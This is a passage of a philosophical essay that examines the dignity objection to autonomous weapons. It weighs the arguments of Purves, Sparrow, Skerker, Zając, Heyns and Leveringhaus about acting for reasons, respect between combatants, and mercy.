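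They leave open what moral judgement requires instead. It might be consciousness, practical wisdom, or the ability to adjust one's principles and intuitions about cases until they fit together. They think computers can have none of these, relying partly on the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's argument that lists of instructions could never reproduce the tacit knowledge behind human decisions. In a later paper, *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, Jenkins and Purves (2016) also call it plausible that robots will lack empathy and other capacities that human moral decisions depend on.

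Danaher finds the first premise weaker than it looks. Programmers can have a machine infer patterns from a large set of sample cases without writing down any moral principles. In principle, they could also copy how a human brain works. He thinks it is unwise to say in advance what no machine could do, though he does not claim that either method will succeed. His point about learning from cases has become more important since 2015, because much of today's AI is trained this way. A machine could run on a learning procedure even if nobody can codify morality. A defender of the premise could insist that the procedure is still a list of instructions, but those instructions describe how to learn.

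Even if the argument succeeded, it would do little to support the dignity objection. It implies that machines will make moral mistakes that a person of good judgement would avoid. Purves and colleagues distinguish these from empirical mistakes, such as taking a shovel for a rifle, and practical mistakes, such as firing too late, and they grant that machines may make fewer of both. But in the case of the soldier on the hillside, the weapon makes no mistake, so any complaint he has must rest on their other argument.

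### The sociopath and the racist

The second argument would apply even if programmers could codify morality perfectly. Purves and colleagues claim that acting well in war means acting for the right reasons, and that a machine cannot act for reasons at all.

Purves and colleagues write, "Because AI cannot act for reasons, it cannot act for the right reasons." They consider two accounts of acting for a reason. On one familiar account, a person acts for a reason when a belief and a desire together move her to act, as when a medic crosses a road because she wants to help a wounded man and believes he is on the other side. On the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's account, she must take some fact to count in favour of what she does. Purves and colleagues think that a computer running a program meets neither condition, because it has no beliefs or desires and does not take any fact to count in favour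 of an action. It produces a response that its rules determine.

To show that acting for the right reasons matters morally, Purves and colleagues describe a sociopath who wants to serve as a soldier. He cannot appreciate moral reasons, so he does not see the fact that a shot would kill someone as a reason not to fire. But he obeys every rule of war, and we are certain he always will. They expect that most of us would still be uneasy about sending him into combat. If we are, we should be equally uneasy about an autonomous weapon, which does not appreciate moral reasons either.

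Purves and colleagues also describe a racist who fights for a country with a just cause. He kills only enemy combatants and follows all the rules, but he kills because he hates their ethnic group. Something seems wrong with what he does, even though a decent soldier would have fired the same shots. They connect this to the traditional requirement that a state go to war with the right intention, and argue that if intention matters for a whole war, it should matter for the acts that make it up.

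Zając doubts the intuition about the sociopath. In real life nobody could be certain that such a man would go on obeying the rules, and our unease may be a well-founded fear that he will one day do something horrific. Telling people to assume he won't may not remove that fear. He thinks we might be able to have this certainty about a machine. He also asks who would go in the sociopath's place. It might be an idealist, who would then risk his life and his character.

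Zając adds that real soldiers enlist for many reasons, including adventure, pay, comradeship and family tradition. If only those who acted from the right motives could fight, most soldiers on the just side of most wars would be excluded. Purves and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They admit that some sociopaths get into every army, but distinguish tolerating a few from adopting a policy of deploying them in large numbers, which fielding autonomous weapons would resemble. That difference matters to a government choosing a policy, but it is harder to see why it would matter to the man on the hillside, who faces only one such attacker.

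The racist also differs from the sociopath in acting for a bad reason rather than merely lacking a good one. An employer who rejects a job applicant because of her race wrongs her, even if a fair employer would have rejected her too. She would not have the same complaint if the employer had relied on a sound written test, even though a test has no reasons of its own, good or bad. We can therefore infer little from the racist soldier about a weapon, which has no hatred to act on.

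In *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022), the philosopher Garry Young uses this difference to argue for autonomous weapons. Regular troops will probably act for the right reasons, but some will not. Young thinks it is morally better to send a machine that cannot act for the wrong reasons than troops who may. On this ground, only ideal soldiers, who could be relied on to have the right reasons, would be preferable to machines, and he adds that even this preference could be challenged if machines would preserve more lives. Someone who thinks that having no moral reason is as bad as having a vicious one will reject his conclusion, but most people would probably rather face the sociopath than the racist if both keep the rules.

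### The commander's reasons

Nobody objects that a rifle does not act for reasons, because the soldier holding it does. Perhaps it is likewise enough that the people who send an autonomous weapon have reasons. *A case for “killer robots”* quotes a version of this reply by Burri, who says that such weapons need not be sophisticated moral deliberators, as long as a conscientious commander uses them only where the weapons can identify conditions that make killing permissible. For example, an officer might send one against a column of tanks in an empty desert but keep it out of a town.

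Purves and colleagues have in mind weapons whose decisions could puzzle even their builders. A commander who releases one may have good reasons for the attack as a whole but no reason specific to the man it selects. But a commander who orders an artillery barrage is often in the same position. Zając notes that the reply works best for simple machines, which pass on their programmers' intentions directly. As a machine becomes more independent, its behaviour expresses those intentions less directly. Young also considers whether a weapon's behaviour directly expresses its commander's reasons, but denies that this would favour human troops over machines. There is a separate dispute about how far the decision to kill belongs to the weapon.

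Purves and colleagues accept an awkward consequence of their view. They concede that a landmine improved to recognize civilians and let them pass is open to a moral objection that does not apply to an ordinary mine, which kills whoever steps on it. On their view, only the improved mine chooses whom to kill, and it does so without the right reasons. They add that sparing civilians counts heavily in the improved mine's favor. Still, it is odd that changing a mine to spare civilians would give it a new moral defect. A critic might take this as evidence that the argument is flawed, while a defender can say that a change can be a great improvement overall and still introduce something bad.

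### Permissibility and character

These cases reflect a general dispute about whether an agent's state of mind can make an act wrong, or only shows what the agent is like. Zając separates the value of what an act brings about, the credit the agent deserves for it, and what it reveals about the agent's character. The sociopath deserves no credit and his character is disturbing. But if his country is defending itself justly, his commanders would not tell him to stop. They would in effect tell him to "keep doing what you have been doing, just feel differently about it". Zając concludes that the fault is in the man and his inner life, not in his actions.

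The value of some acts does seem to depend on their motives. Purves and colleagues give the example of giving someone flowers, which loses most of its point if the giver does not care. Zając answers that rescuing a country from invasion is more like giving it a lifetime's supply of chocolate, which is welcome whatever the motive. Intention has a more serious role in the ethics of war, where many philosophers hold that a pilot may bomb an arms factory while foreseeing that some neighbours will die, but may not bomb it in order to kill them. If they are right, a person's state of mind sometimes affects whether an act is permissible. But the intention to kill the neighbours counts against the pilot because he is aiming at something forbidden, and it does not follow that an act with no intention behind it is forbidden too.

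Zając also rejects the inference that because intentions matter in judging whole wars, they matter in judging single shots. A state that intervenes abroad for conquest will usually fight differently from one that intervenes to stop a massacre, so its intention affects what happens to people. But a sniper who kills a war criminal about to hurt a civilian does the same thing whether he acts from mercy or cruelty.

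Kant supports the argument less than one might expect, given how much of the dignity objection comes from him. In the *Groundwork* (4:397), he describes a shopkeeper who charges every customer the same price because honesty is good for business. Kant denies that this has moral worth, but the customers still get the honest treatment they were owed. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (6:219), he distinguishes an act's legality, which requires only that it conform with the law, from its morality, which requires acting from duty. An enemy soldier's rights under the law of war seem to be claims to legality. Purves and colleagues say that their objection can be put as the claim that machines are incapable of morally worthy actions. If so, it may identify something missing from the killing without showing that the person killed has a complaint.

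They could respond that killing is unlike selling groceries, and that when we take people's lives we owe them, among other things, a reason that someone has taken seriously. Many readers will find that plausible, but it restates the respect condition without arguing for it. A later paper by Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, acknowledges that critics have had difficulty explaining why it should matter much whether a human or a machine kills a combatant.

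In their 2015 paper, Purves and colleagues treat the absence of the right reasons behind a machine's decision as a pro tanto wrong, which a large enough reduction in moral or practical mistakes could outweigh. Their argument therefore does not support the absolute prohibition that Heyns wanted.

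## Killing as a relation between persons

One explanation of why it might matter whether a human or a machine kills a soldier is that killing in war is something one person does to another, and an autonomous weapon removes the person who kills. The idea that even hostile acts are relations between persons comes from the American philosopher Thomas Nagel, who was writing about the Vietnam War, not autonomous weapons.

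### Nagel on hostility

Nagel (1972), in *War and Massacre*, asks why some acts in war are wrong even when they would prevent something worse. A utilitarian considers only what will happen, while an absolutist, in Nagel's sense, also considers what he is doing to people and refuses to do certain things to anyone, whatever the benefit. Nagel is not defending pacifism, so he has to show how a soldier can shoot an enemy and still treat him as a person, and why the same soldier cannot torture the enemy or bomb his family.

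Nagel answers that "hostility is a personal relation", so anyone who attacks another person must be able to point to something about that person that justifies the attack. A candidate who thinks her opponent would be a disaster in office may attack his record, but she may not blackmail him over his wife's alcoholism, because his wife's drinking has nothing to do with why she opposes him. In war, a soldier who turns a machine gun on a man throwing grenades is responding directly to what the man is doing. He could also stop the man by shooting the man's wife and children nearby, but they threaten nobody, and he would be using them to get at someone else. Nagel thinks the bombing of Hiroshima used people in the same way on a larger scale. He applies the same idea to flamethrowers and dum-dum bullets, which do far more damage than it takes to stop a soldier and so attack "the men, not the soldiers".

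A general requirement underlies these cases, though Nagel finds it difficult to state. Whatever we intentionally do to another person must be "aimed at him as a subject". It must express an attitude to him and not just to the situation, and he should be able to recognize that he is its object. Otherwise the attack becomes "a purely bureaucratic operation". Nagel's rough test is to imagine what the attacker could say to the victim. A soldier with a bayonet could say, "It's either you or me," but nobody could offer the people of Hiroshima the excuse that burning them would give their government a reason to surrender.

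Read strictly, this requirement rules out much ordinary warfare. An artillery crew firing over a hill has no attitude toward any particular man it hits, and he will never know who shelled him. Nagel allows in a footnote that modern war may be too impersonal to count as an acceptable form of hostility, in which case his view would in practice imply pacifism. Anyone who uses Nagel against autonomous weapons therefore needs a reading that excludes them but still permits artillery.

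### The missing relation

The philosopher Robert Sparrow tried to provide one in 2016. He doubts that robots could fight lawfully in cities in the foreseeable future, but concedes that against submarines, tanks or aircraft in a limited area they might identify military targets reliably, perhaps better than people do. In an interview with the journal Ethics & International Affairs, he said that he objects to systems in which "an onboard computer is choosing the targets", not to the Predator and Reaper drones, which people control remotely.

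His argument has five steps:

1. An attack in war is permissible only if it is compatible with a relation of respect between the attacker and the people it may kill.
2. Attackers maintain this relation by acknowledging the facts about those people that make it lawful to attack them or to put them at risk.
3. Only a moral agent can acknowledge such facts.
4. When an autonomous weapon selects a target, no moral agent decides whether that person lives or dies.
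5. So the relation is missing, and the attack is disrespectful.

The second step makes Nagel's requirement easier to meet, because the attacker doesn't have to know the enemy or feel anything about him. Someone who checks whether a man is a civilian before firing accepts that the man may have a right not to be attacked. Sparrow sees this as a way of acknowledging the man's humanity, and an artillery crew can do it by finding out what it is shelling. A weapon can also check for a uniform or a rifle, but Sparrow thinks the relation is between members of Kant's kingdom of ends, the community of rational beings who owe each other respect, and no current machine belongs to it.

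The fourth step is the weakest, as Sparrow recognises. We can think of the robot as a tool an officer uses to kill people, so that the relation is between the officer and the people who die. She does not know who they will be, but neither does an officer who launches a cruise missile at coordinates a thousand kilometres away. When soldiers lay a landmine, it is not yet determined who will step on it. If these weapons allow a relation of respect, the officer's ignorance cannot rule one out for autonomous weapons. Sparrow adds that the comparison may instead count against the older weapons, since many people are uneasy about landmines.

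Sparrow's partial reply is that advocates praise autonomous weapons for making complex decisions without human help, and the more complex those decisions are, the harder it is to believe that the officer's intention passes through the machine to the man it kills. But he suspects that this reply relies on a richer kind of autonomy than he assumed at the start. He says some weapons under development probably have no agency at all.

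Skerker and colleagues doubt that a weapon can break the relation between the officer and the target unless it is a full moral agent. If it is one, they argue, it can acknowledge the target's status itself. Sparrow would need an agent that is independent enough to cut off the officer's intention but too limited to have moral relations of its own. A fierce dog let loose in a street might be an example, since its owner hardly chooses whom it bites. But we still blame the owner, which suggests that such an intermediary does not break the relation between the person who releases it and the victim.

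### What sending a robot expresses

Sparrow therefore offers another argument, which does not depend on the fourth step. Even if the officer does have a relation to the people her weapon kills, it may be one of disrespect, because of what sending a robot expresses.

Sparrow compares sending a robot to kill someone to mutilating the dead. Mutilation causes the dead enemy no pain, but people widely regard it as a war crime because it expresses contempt for his humanity. Societies differ over what counts as mutilation, but the obligation to respect corpses is deeper and changes less. Sparrow argues that shared understandings also partly settle how we show respect to living enemies, and that most people already feel that sending a robot to kill someone shows profound disrespect for the value of a life. Nagel also leaves room for convention. He says that punching someone who insults you seems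 appropriate because, in our culture, a punch is an insult as well as an injury.

Sparrow can use this argument to answer the objection that the same missile kills in the same way whether it comes from an autonomous aircraft, a remotely flown one or a helicopter with a crew. If the officer counts as the killer because the robot is her tool, the robot is part of her means of killing, and we can ask whether those means are acceptable.

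Sparrow admits that relying on convention makes the case much weaker than critics of the weapons might like. He still thinks it can support a treaty that bans them as *mala in se*, or evil in themselves, and he compares the campaign for such a treaty with earlier campaigns against chemical weapons and cluster munitions. If the campaign succeeds, he expects people to say that the weapons were already evil before the ban. This is a little awkward, because if shared attitudes make the weapons disrespectful, a campaign that changes those attitudes helps to create the wrong. Sparrow can reply that people already hold these attitudes, but then his argument depends on what people actually think.

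An insult can be real even if it depends on convention. Spitting at a stranger is insulting partly because people understand it that way, and that doesn't excuse it. The comparison with mutilating corpses has a different weakness. Someone who mutilates a body usually has no purpose apart from showing contempt or terrifying others. An officer may send a robot to keep her own soldiers alive or because she thinks it will hit fewer bystanders, and these purposes give people less reason to see contempt in her choice.

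### Jenkins and Purves's reply

Jenkins and Purves (2016) replied to Sparrow's *Robots and Respect*. They argue that the distinction he draws between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is illusory, so it cannot support a moral difference. They also think that if autonomous weapons would probably kill fewer civilians than soldiers would, sending them wherever an army could permissibly send soldiers would be consistent with an ordinary understanding of respect. They cite AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, as evidence that a machine can outperform people whether or not it understands what it is doing.

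Skerker and colleagues recount how the argument about civilians uses Nagel's view against Sparrow. Nagel condemned attacks that aim at an enemy "through the mundane life and survival of their countrymen", and a weapon that hit only fighters would never do that. But sparing bystanders shows respect for the bystanders, not for the soldier on the hillside. Sparrow similarly replied that it is a mistake to consider only the non-combatants whom the weapons would spare.

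In his rejoinder, *Robots as "Evil Means"?* (2016), Sparrow also rejects the view that a weapon is evil in itself only if it cannot be used discriminately. Armies can lay anti-personnel mines in marked fields and fence civilians out. And if the category of evil weapons came entirely from the rules on civilians and excessive harm, it would add nothing to those rules. He finds the claim that such weapons cause disproportionate suffering more persuasive, but thinks it weakens when we look honestly at what accepted weapons do to people. In a note, he says that using a weapon that is evil in itself is a moral tragedy even if it saves lives, and that only the most hardline would refuse to use one however many lives were at stake. This is more moderate than the absolute constraint Heyns defended.

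Skerker and colleagues remain unconvinced, because poison gas, napalm and starvation are cruel to the people they kill, and autonomous weapons need not be. This is a strong reply on Nagel's terms, since he objects to flamethrowers because of the pain and disfigurement they cause. It is weaker against the example of the corpse, which involves disrespect without suffering.

They also suggest that Sparrow may have missed the point of Nagel's argument, which they read as mainly about why a particular person becomes a target. An attacker respects a man by targeting him for something he has chosen to do, such as becoming a combatant, and disrespects him by targeting him for his ethnicity or for being in a certain place. A sophisticated weapon could make that distinction. The grenade thrower fits this reading well, since his own action justifies shooting him. But Nagel also writes about the attitude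 that an attack should express, and a machine has no attitudes. He didn't have to separate the two ideas in 1972, when he could assume that a human was aiming the weapon.

Zając objects that the relation Sparrow wants does not exist in almost all modern combat, and he sees no reason why victims of aggression should have to form relationships with the aggressors before they may fight them off. This is slightly unfair to Sparrow, who asks only that attackers acknowledge the status of the people they attack. Zając has a better reply to the charge that autonomous weapons treat enemies like vermin, a label he says Sparrow used in a draft. He argues that a weapon that complied with the law would have to give soldiers the opportunity to surrender, which nobody gives vermin.

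### Permissions between soldiers

In 2020, Michael Skerker, Jenkins and Purves proposed their own distinction between autonomous weapons and other long-distance weapons. They begin by asking why soldiers who kill each other in war do not wrong each other. They accept the doctrine of the moral equality of combatants, under which soldiers on both sides are equally permitted to fight and equally liable to attack, as long as they follow the rules of war and represent basically just states.

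They base this on a duty to support just institutions, including foreign ones. A tourist who has to obey a foreign police officer is not wronged if the officer is doing his job properly, because she owes it to the people he protects not to obstruct him. Similarly, a soldier gives up his claim not to be attacked by enemy soldiers who are protecting their own country, and those soldiers give up theirs against him. Soldiers don't actually sign an agreement, but the authors "model" them as having agreed, because rules of this kind let each side defend its people while limiting the suffering of both. They call the arrangement a martial contract.

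On their account, only someone who can bear duties can receive such a permission, because the holder has to be able to judge whether to use it. A landlord who may evict a tenant for unpaid rent, for example, can also see that the tenant's sudden illness is a reason to wait. Children, animals and machines cannot hold permissions of this kind. Even a weapon that behaved just like a responsible agent would fall short, in their view, because without projects of its own or a sense of its own mortality it could not understand the value of a life. The officer also cannot pass her own permission on to the weapon, just as an accountant who may read a client's records may not send them to another firm, and a business executive cannot hand a negotiation over to his seven-year-old daughter. So an officer who deploys an autonomous weapon breaks the contract and disrespects the soldiers it targets.

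This theory is more precise than Sparrow's about who has a complaint and why. On this theory, the soldier on the hillside gave up his right against attack only with respect to human attackers, so the officer who sent the weapon violated the part of the right he kept. The theory also distinguishes autonomous weapons from guns, because the soldier who fires a rifle, not the rifle, targets the enemy at any range.

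The accountant example, however, supports the authors only if an autonomous weapon is more like another firm than like software. An accountant can normally run a client's records through tax software without asking, since the software is not another person reading them, and the authors themselves say that machines cannot hold permissions. They would answer that the weapon still does something only a permission-holder may do, which is to target a person. Whether the weapon or the officer does the targeting is the same question that troubled Sparrow.

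The terms of the contract are also a problem. Nobody signed it, so they depend on what soldiers would have reason to accept, and a soldier might well accept machines that were better than humans at noticing surrender. The paper calls granting a right to a machine "a kind of category mistake", but the soldier could instead give enemy officers permission to use the machine, as he does with artillery.

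The authors want to explain why killing by robots strikes people as grotesque, and they take no position on whether this objection outweighs the good the weapons might do. They work out the contract for volunteers and leave conscripts to a more complex argument. They also admit that the lack of permission to kill does not explain the horror people feel, because terrorists lack permission too, and the thought of being killed by one seems to provoke a different emotion. One of the three authors does not share this special aversion to death by robot.

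### Snipers, missiles and drones

A sniper may watch a man for an hour before shooting him. The sniper knows that he is killing a person and chooses this one because he is an enemy soldier, so the shot meets both Sparrow's requirement and that of the martial contract. It may not meet Nagel's requirement that the victim be able to recognize the attitude behind the attack, because the man may be dead before he hears anything. We could relax Nagel's requirement and ask only that the man would have understood the shot if he had known the facts. But then a soldier killed by an autonomous weapon could meet it too, since he could understand that the weapon fired because he was fighting.

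Cruise missiles produce a sharper conflict. Suppose an officer launches one at a barracks. For Sparrow, her ignorance of who is inside does not rule out respect, and for Skerker and colleagues she is the one doing the targeting. But if the garrison left that morning and refugees moved in, the missile will kill them, while an autonomous weapon that examined the building first might not fire. The autonomous weapon does better if respect requires that something about the victim justify the attack, because it responds to facts about the people inside. The missile does better if respect requires a person to choose the victim, because the officer makes the whole decision rather than part of it, although she never chose the refugees.

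Remotely flown drones are less open to the dignity objection because a pilot selects the target. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* applies the same reasoning to software that only gives advice, arguing that people maintain respect for those affected if they still make the decision to kill. It also suggests that if we may not treat persons as mere means, it seems wrong to let a mere means decide how to treat them. But if a machine is a mere means, it is natural to say that somebody else is deciding through it.

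Any relation between the pilot and the man below depends entirely on what happens at the pilot's end.

### What people think of robots that kill

Sparrow's second argument relies on shared attitudes, so evidence about those attitudes matters. He cites a survey that found high levels of public hostility to letting robots kill. Skerker and colleagues do not dismiss such data but think they need critical assessment before anyone treats them as decisive. But people can oppose autonomous weapons without finding them disrespectful, for instance because they expect the machines to malfunction.

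Survey experiments can help separate these reasons by giving different groups different descriptions of a weapon. The political scientist Michael Horowitz reported two such experiments with Americans in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016). He found that people became more willing to develop autonomous weapons if other countries or armed groups might do so, and much more willing to use them if this would protect American troops. People who regarded these weapons as comparable to mutilating the dead would probably not be swayed in this way.

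*Algorithmic Aversion?*, a later survey experiment with Americans by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, examined more directly why people oppose autonomous weapons. Attitudes depended significantly on whether the weapons were more or less prone to error than human-operated ones, and hardly at all on worries about who would be responsible. The study found limited evidence that people concerned about dignity were more likely to oppose the weapons. At least part of the opposition therefore seems to weaken when the machine is more accurate.

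These findings are awkward for Sparrow but do not refute him. People can support a weapon because it saves lives and still feel that using it shows contempt. To test his claim, researchers would have to ask people who might be targets, as well as citizens of the country that owns the robot, what they think sending it expresses.

Sparrow does consider Brian Williams's argument that civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes on militants to operations by the Pakistani army, because the army was much more destructive. Sparrow answers that choosing between two threats is not meaningful consent. He is right, but the preference may still be evidence about insult. If Williams is right, people who had to live with both threats cared a great deal about how much destruction each would cause, though the drones in question had human pilots.

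It is also uncertain how widely people share the attitude Sparrow describes. The military ethicist Deane-Peter Baker writes in *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons*, published by The Strategy Bridge, that China's written submissions to the UN's group of governmental experts included essentially all the objections listed by the Red Cross except the one about dignity. A government's submission is weak evidence of what its people feel, but someone arguing from convention cannot just assume that everyone shares the convention.

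### Weapons with a switch

Baker also raises a practical difficulty. He expects armies to prefer weapons that can operate either autonomously or by remote control. When an aircraft of this kind kills someone, outside observers will find it difficult or impossible to tell which mode it was in, so they can say only that the victim's dignity might have been violated.

Baker grants that this does not refute the objection, since a peeping Tom whom nobody catches still violates his victim's privacy. But he thinks an invisible wrong is an uncomfortable basis for regulating war, where existing rules deal almost entirely with physical harm and suffering.

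The difficulty is greater for some versions of the objection than for others. If an autonomous weapon violates a right that soldiers never gave up, the case is like the peeping Tom's. If the wrong lies in what the attack expresses, secrecy need not remove it, because a man who mutilates a corpse in secret still treats it with contempt. But an officer who switches the aircraft to autonomous mode because the radio link is failing may feel no contempt, and nobody else will know that there was anything to interpret. The difficulty is greatest for Nagel's requirement that the victim should be able to recognize the attitude behind the attack, because the man under the aircraft cannot tell which mode it is in.

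## Mercy and the freedom not to kill

According to one version of the dignity objection, a person facing death has a claim to at least the possibility that his killer will relent, and an autonomous weapon takes this possibility away. A pilot who flies an aircraft by remote control can still decide to spare the man below, even if he never learns that she was watching him.

George Orwell described a change of mind like this in his memoir of the Spanish Civil War. A half-dressed man jumped out of the enemy trench and ran along the top, holding up his trousers. Orwell had come to Spain to shoot fascists, but he didn't fire. He admitted that he was a poor shot and would probably have missed, but said he held back partly because of the trousers, since a man holding them up "is visibly a fellow-creature". *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) takes the story from the philosopher Michael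 Walzer, who discusses it with other cases of soldiers who refused to shoot an enemy, in one case a man taking a bath. The law of war permits shooting even a bathing soldier, who may be fighting again the next day.

### What an autonomous weapon removes

Heyns writes that an attack has until now had to pass two thresholds. It must be legal, and a human being must think it warranted in the particular case. Sometimes a soldier decides that a shot is "lawful, but it's awful" and does not take it. Heyns's example is Franz Stigler, a German pilot who came across a damaged Allied bomber in December 1943. Shooting it down would have qualified him for a Knight's Cross, but he escorted it to safety. A weapon set to use all the force the law allows would apply only the legal threshold, so it would kill some people whom a soldier would have spared.

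Heyns also objects on behalf of people whom no soldier would have spared. He argues that a machine's target has no way, "futile or not", to appeal to the enemy's humanity. He concedes that many targets in modern war have no real chance to make such an appeal, but thinks the hope of making one has never completely disappeared. In his view, people need hope, and knowing that a machine may one day kill them affects their dignity now.

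The political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, restates an argument from his 2016 book *Ethics and Autonomous Weapons*. He says human agency in war consists in being able to refuse an order to fire, and soldiers have often refused. An autonomous weapon will attack once it has picked a target, so nobody can revise the decision to kill. In a 2018 article he wrote that such machines cannot pity "the poor sod" in front of them and put down their guns.

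Leveringhaus argues that killing someone can be permissible even though it would be better not to. He denies that enemy soldiers have a claim to be spared, and says his argument does not depend on dignity. He therefore treats the loss of human agency as a drawback that saving enough lives could outweigh, although he puts the burden of proof on those who want the weapons. His view is easier to defend than Heyns's, but accepting it means giving up the claim that the weapon's users wrong the soldier they kill.

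Shany and Shereshevsky try to restore the link with dignity. They think the choice itself matters, whether a soldier holds fire out of compassion, on principle or on a whim. On their account, a dignified life includes the sense that nobody has decided in advance how it will end. They add that the law of war permits soldiers to attack the enemy but never requires them to. Armies now use that permission selectively, whereas machines that attacked every lawful target would fight to the legal limit. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that a dramatic reduction in suffering could override their argument.

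The claim that the outcome is fixed in advance is hard to reconcile with another common complaint, that autonomous weapons are unpredictable. Leveringhaus himself says that we might not know when, where or whom such a weapon will kill. And if only an open outcome mattered, programmers could make the weapon hold fire at random one time in a hundred, but nobody would call that respect. Orwell's story is moving because he held his fire over something he saw in the man, and it would be much less moving if he had tossed a coin.

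### Zając on the price of mercy

Zając rejects most dignity arguments or reduces them to arguments of other kinds, but he finds the argument from mercy valid and irreducible. He uses "mercy" to mean sparing a combatant whom one may lawfully kill. He still denies that combatants have a right to mercy, or to anything else beyond the law of war, and he thinks mercy is worth too little to justify a global ban.

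He begins by asking why we admire mercy so much. The attitudes that lead a human soldier to spare an armed enemy also lead him to treat prisoners, civilians and the wounded decently. A soldier who never felt mercy would probably break the law sooner or later. A machine does not have this psychology, so it could obey the law perfectly without ever being merciful. We should therefore ask what mercy is worth apart from the good behaviour that usually comes with it.

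His main example is from the end of the American Civil War. As the Confederates evacuated Richmond, the Union general Ulysses S. Grant saw their army escaping across a bridge. He chose not to bring up artillery, explaining that he "had not the heart" to fire on defeated men and hoped to capture them soon. His mercy put his own soldiers at risk, because the same troops fought them for the next week in some of the most desperate combat of the war. Grant also worried that the Confederates would get away and become guerrillas.

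Unlike a private, Grant at least knew the wider military situation and had the legal authority to expose his men to more danger. Zając concludes that low-ranking soldiers, whom autonomous weapons would replace, probably do more harm than good on average when they spare enemies in a just war. If their war is unjust, they should not be fighting at all.

Zając allows some exceptions. In the First World War, which he treats as unjust on both sides, soldiers who spared each other could start a tacit local truce. Child soldiers and people forced to fight by threats to their families are innocent and deserve special restraint. He cites Paul Scharre, whose small unit was watching a village used by the Taliban when a child of about six came out to act as a spotter. The soldiers refused to consider killing the child, although their restraint threatened their mission and perhaps their lives. Zając thinks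 commanders could deal with most such cases by giving autonomous weapons stricter rules of engagement, the orders governing when a force may fire. In the long run, he expects these weapons to make it useless to send conscripts or children into battle, much as the machine gun ended cavalry charges.

Several of these steps are open to doubt. Zając says that morally warranted acts of mercy would mostly be cases of following the legal principle of military necessity, because the men spared posed little threat. But earlier in the same article he says that killing enemy soldiers almost always satisfies that principle. If so, the law does not require anyone to spare the bather, and sparing him is still mercy.

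Mercy would also carry different risks. Grant's restraint endangered his men because they had to face the enemy again. If machines did the fighting, sparing an enemy would often endanger only equipment, as Zając notes when he discusses child soldiers. His case against mercy is therefore weakest in a war fought by machines, which is the kind he hopes for.

His remark about unjust wars is not much help either. Soldiers on the unjust side should not fight, but they do, and anyone they spare is someone they had no moral right to kill. A global ban would bind their governments too, so the value of their mercy should count when assessing it. The machine gun is also an awkward precedent. It may have ended cavalry charges, but generals in the First World War kept sending infantry against it for years.

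Zając could accept all this and still reject a ban, because his argument requires only that mercy spares fewer people than better targeting would. That may well be true, but we can't tell from stories like those of Stigler and Grant how often soldiers spare a lawful target.

### Whether anyone can be owed mercy

If the bathing soldier had a right to his life at that moment, sparing him would be a matter of justice, not mercy. Some lawyers have tried to give him something like this right. Shany and Shereshevsky recount that the Red Cross guidance on civilians who join in fighting derived a duty to use the least harmful means, even against legitimate targets, from principles of humanity and military necessity. Important states and commentators rejected this duty. If they had accepted it, both soldiers and machines would have had to capture the bather rather than kill him where they safely could.

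But a person can have a right to ask for something without having a right to get it. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives anyone sentenced to death the right to seek a pardon, though it does not entitle them to one. Defenders of the mercy argument could say that a soldier likewise has a right to an enemy who can spare him. This avoids the contradiction of a right to mercy and fits Heyns's complaint that there is no avenue of appeal.

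But in practice, few soldiers in modern war have such an enemy. In Leveringhaus's example, NATO's pilots over Kosovo flew at 15,000 feet, received coordinates and never saw the people they bombed. He points out that each pilot still had to decide whether to release the bomb. That is a real choice, but a pilot who sees only coordinates has no more reason to pity one person than another. An officer can also decide not to launch an autonomous weapon. Autonomous weapons can therefore satisfy a right to the possibility of mercy if it means that somebody could have refused at some stage. If it means that somebody must see the victim and be able to relent, bombers and artillery often violate it too. Leveringhaus accepts a similar consequence of his own argument, and says that many established weapons may be more problematic than people assume.

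### A chance that rarely comes to anything

Even a slim chance of survival is worth something. Suppose, for illustration, that human soldiers spare one lawful target in a thousand out of pity. A machine that spared none would kill those people. But Zając expects machines, which need not protect themselves, to capture or wound enemies more often rather than kill them. If that saved two in a thousand, a soldier who wanted the best chance of survival would prefer to face the machine.

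So Heyns has to give hope some value apart from the odds. Hope plays no part in most of these stories, though. The man with the trousers may not have known that anybody was aiming at him, and if he didn't, being shot would not have cost him any hope of Orwell's mercy. But for someone who sees the attacker coming and has time to plead, being unable even to address the killer is terrible, and it could be so even if the plea would certainly have failed. This is probably the best case for the words "futile or not", but it applies to only a small part of modern killing.

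Heyns would reply that he is thinking of everyone who has to live in a world with these weapons, not only of the moment of death. He thinks such a world would be bleaker because people would be less able to see it as a place where they might find empathy and mercy. This may be right, but it is a reason for everyone to regret the weapons and does not identify a wrong to the particular man they kill.

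### The same freedom and cruelty

A soldier who is free to spare a lawful target is usually also able to kill someone the law protects. The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller (2023) collects research on how soldiers behave under pressure. In one study, angry American soldiers were more likely than others to kick and hit non-combatants and to damage property needlessly. In another, 59% of severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot at people whom nobody could positively identify as combatants. The second result is especially awkward for Leveringhaus, because most of the cadets were willing to obey even though they had the power to refuse.

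Much of Heller's other evidence concerns mistakes, such as tired soldiers shooting when they should have waited. Unlike a mistake, cruelty is often an exercise of freedom. Shany and Shereshevsky recognise that anger counts against arguments from compassion, and they base their own case on choice instead. This does not really avoid the difficulty, because the freedom to act on a whim allows a person to shoot a prisoner as well as to hold fire.

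A better answer is that a human could keep the freedom to show mercy without the freedom to use the weapon for murder. Software could block every unlawful shot and leave the human to decide whether to take the lawful ones. If this worked, the mercy argument would support a human veto over each attack, whether a human or a machine had proposed the target. Leveringhaus warns that an operator's real ability to override a fast system may be "vanishingly small", so the system would have to give the operator enough time to use the veto.

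Even then, mercy could be unfair. Orwell spared a man who struck him as similar to himself, and a soldier with stronger prejudices might see that similarity only in men of his own colour or religion. If he spared those men and shot the rest, every shot might be lawful. The men he shot would have had no right to be spared, but they would have reason to resent how he chose.

### Mercy as a rule

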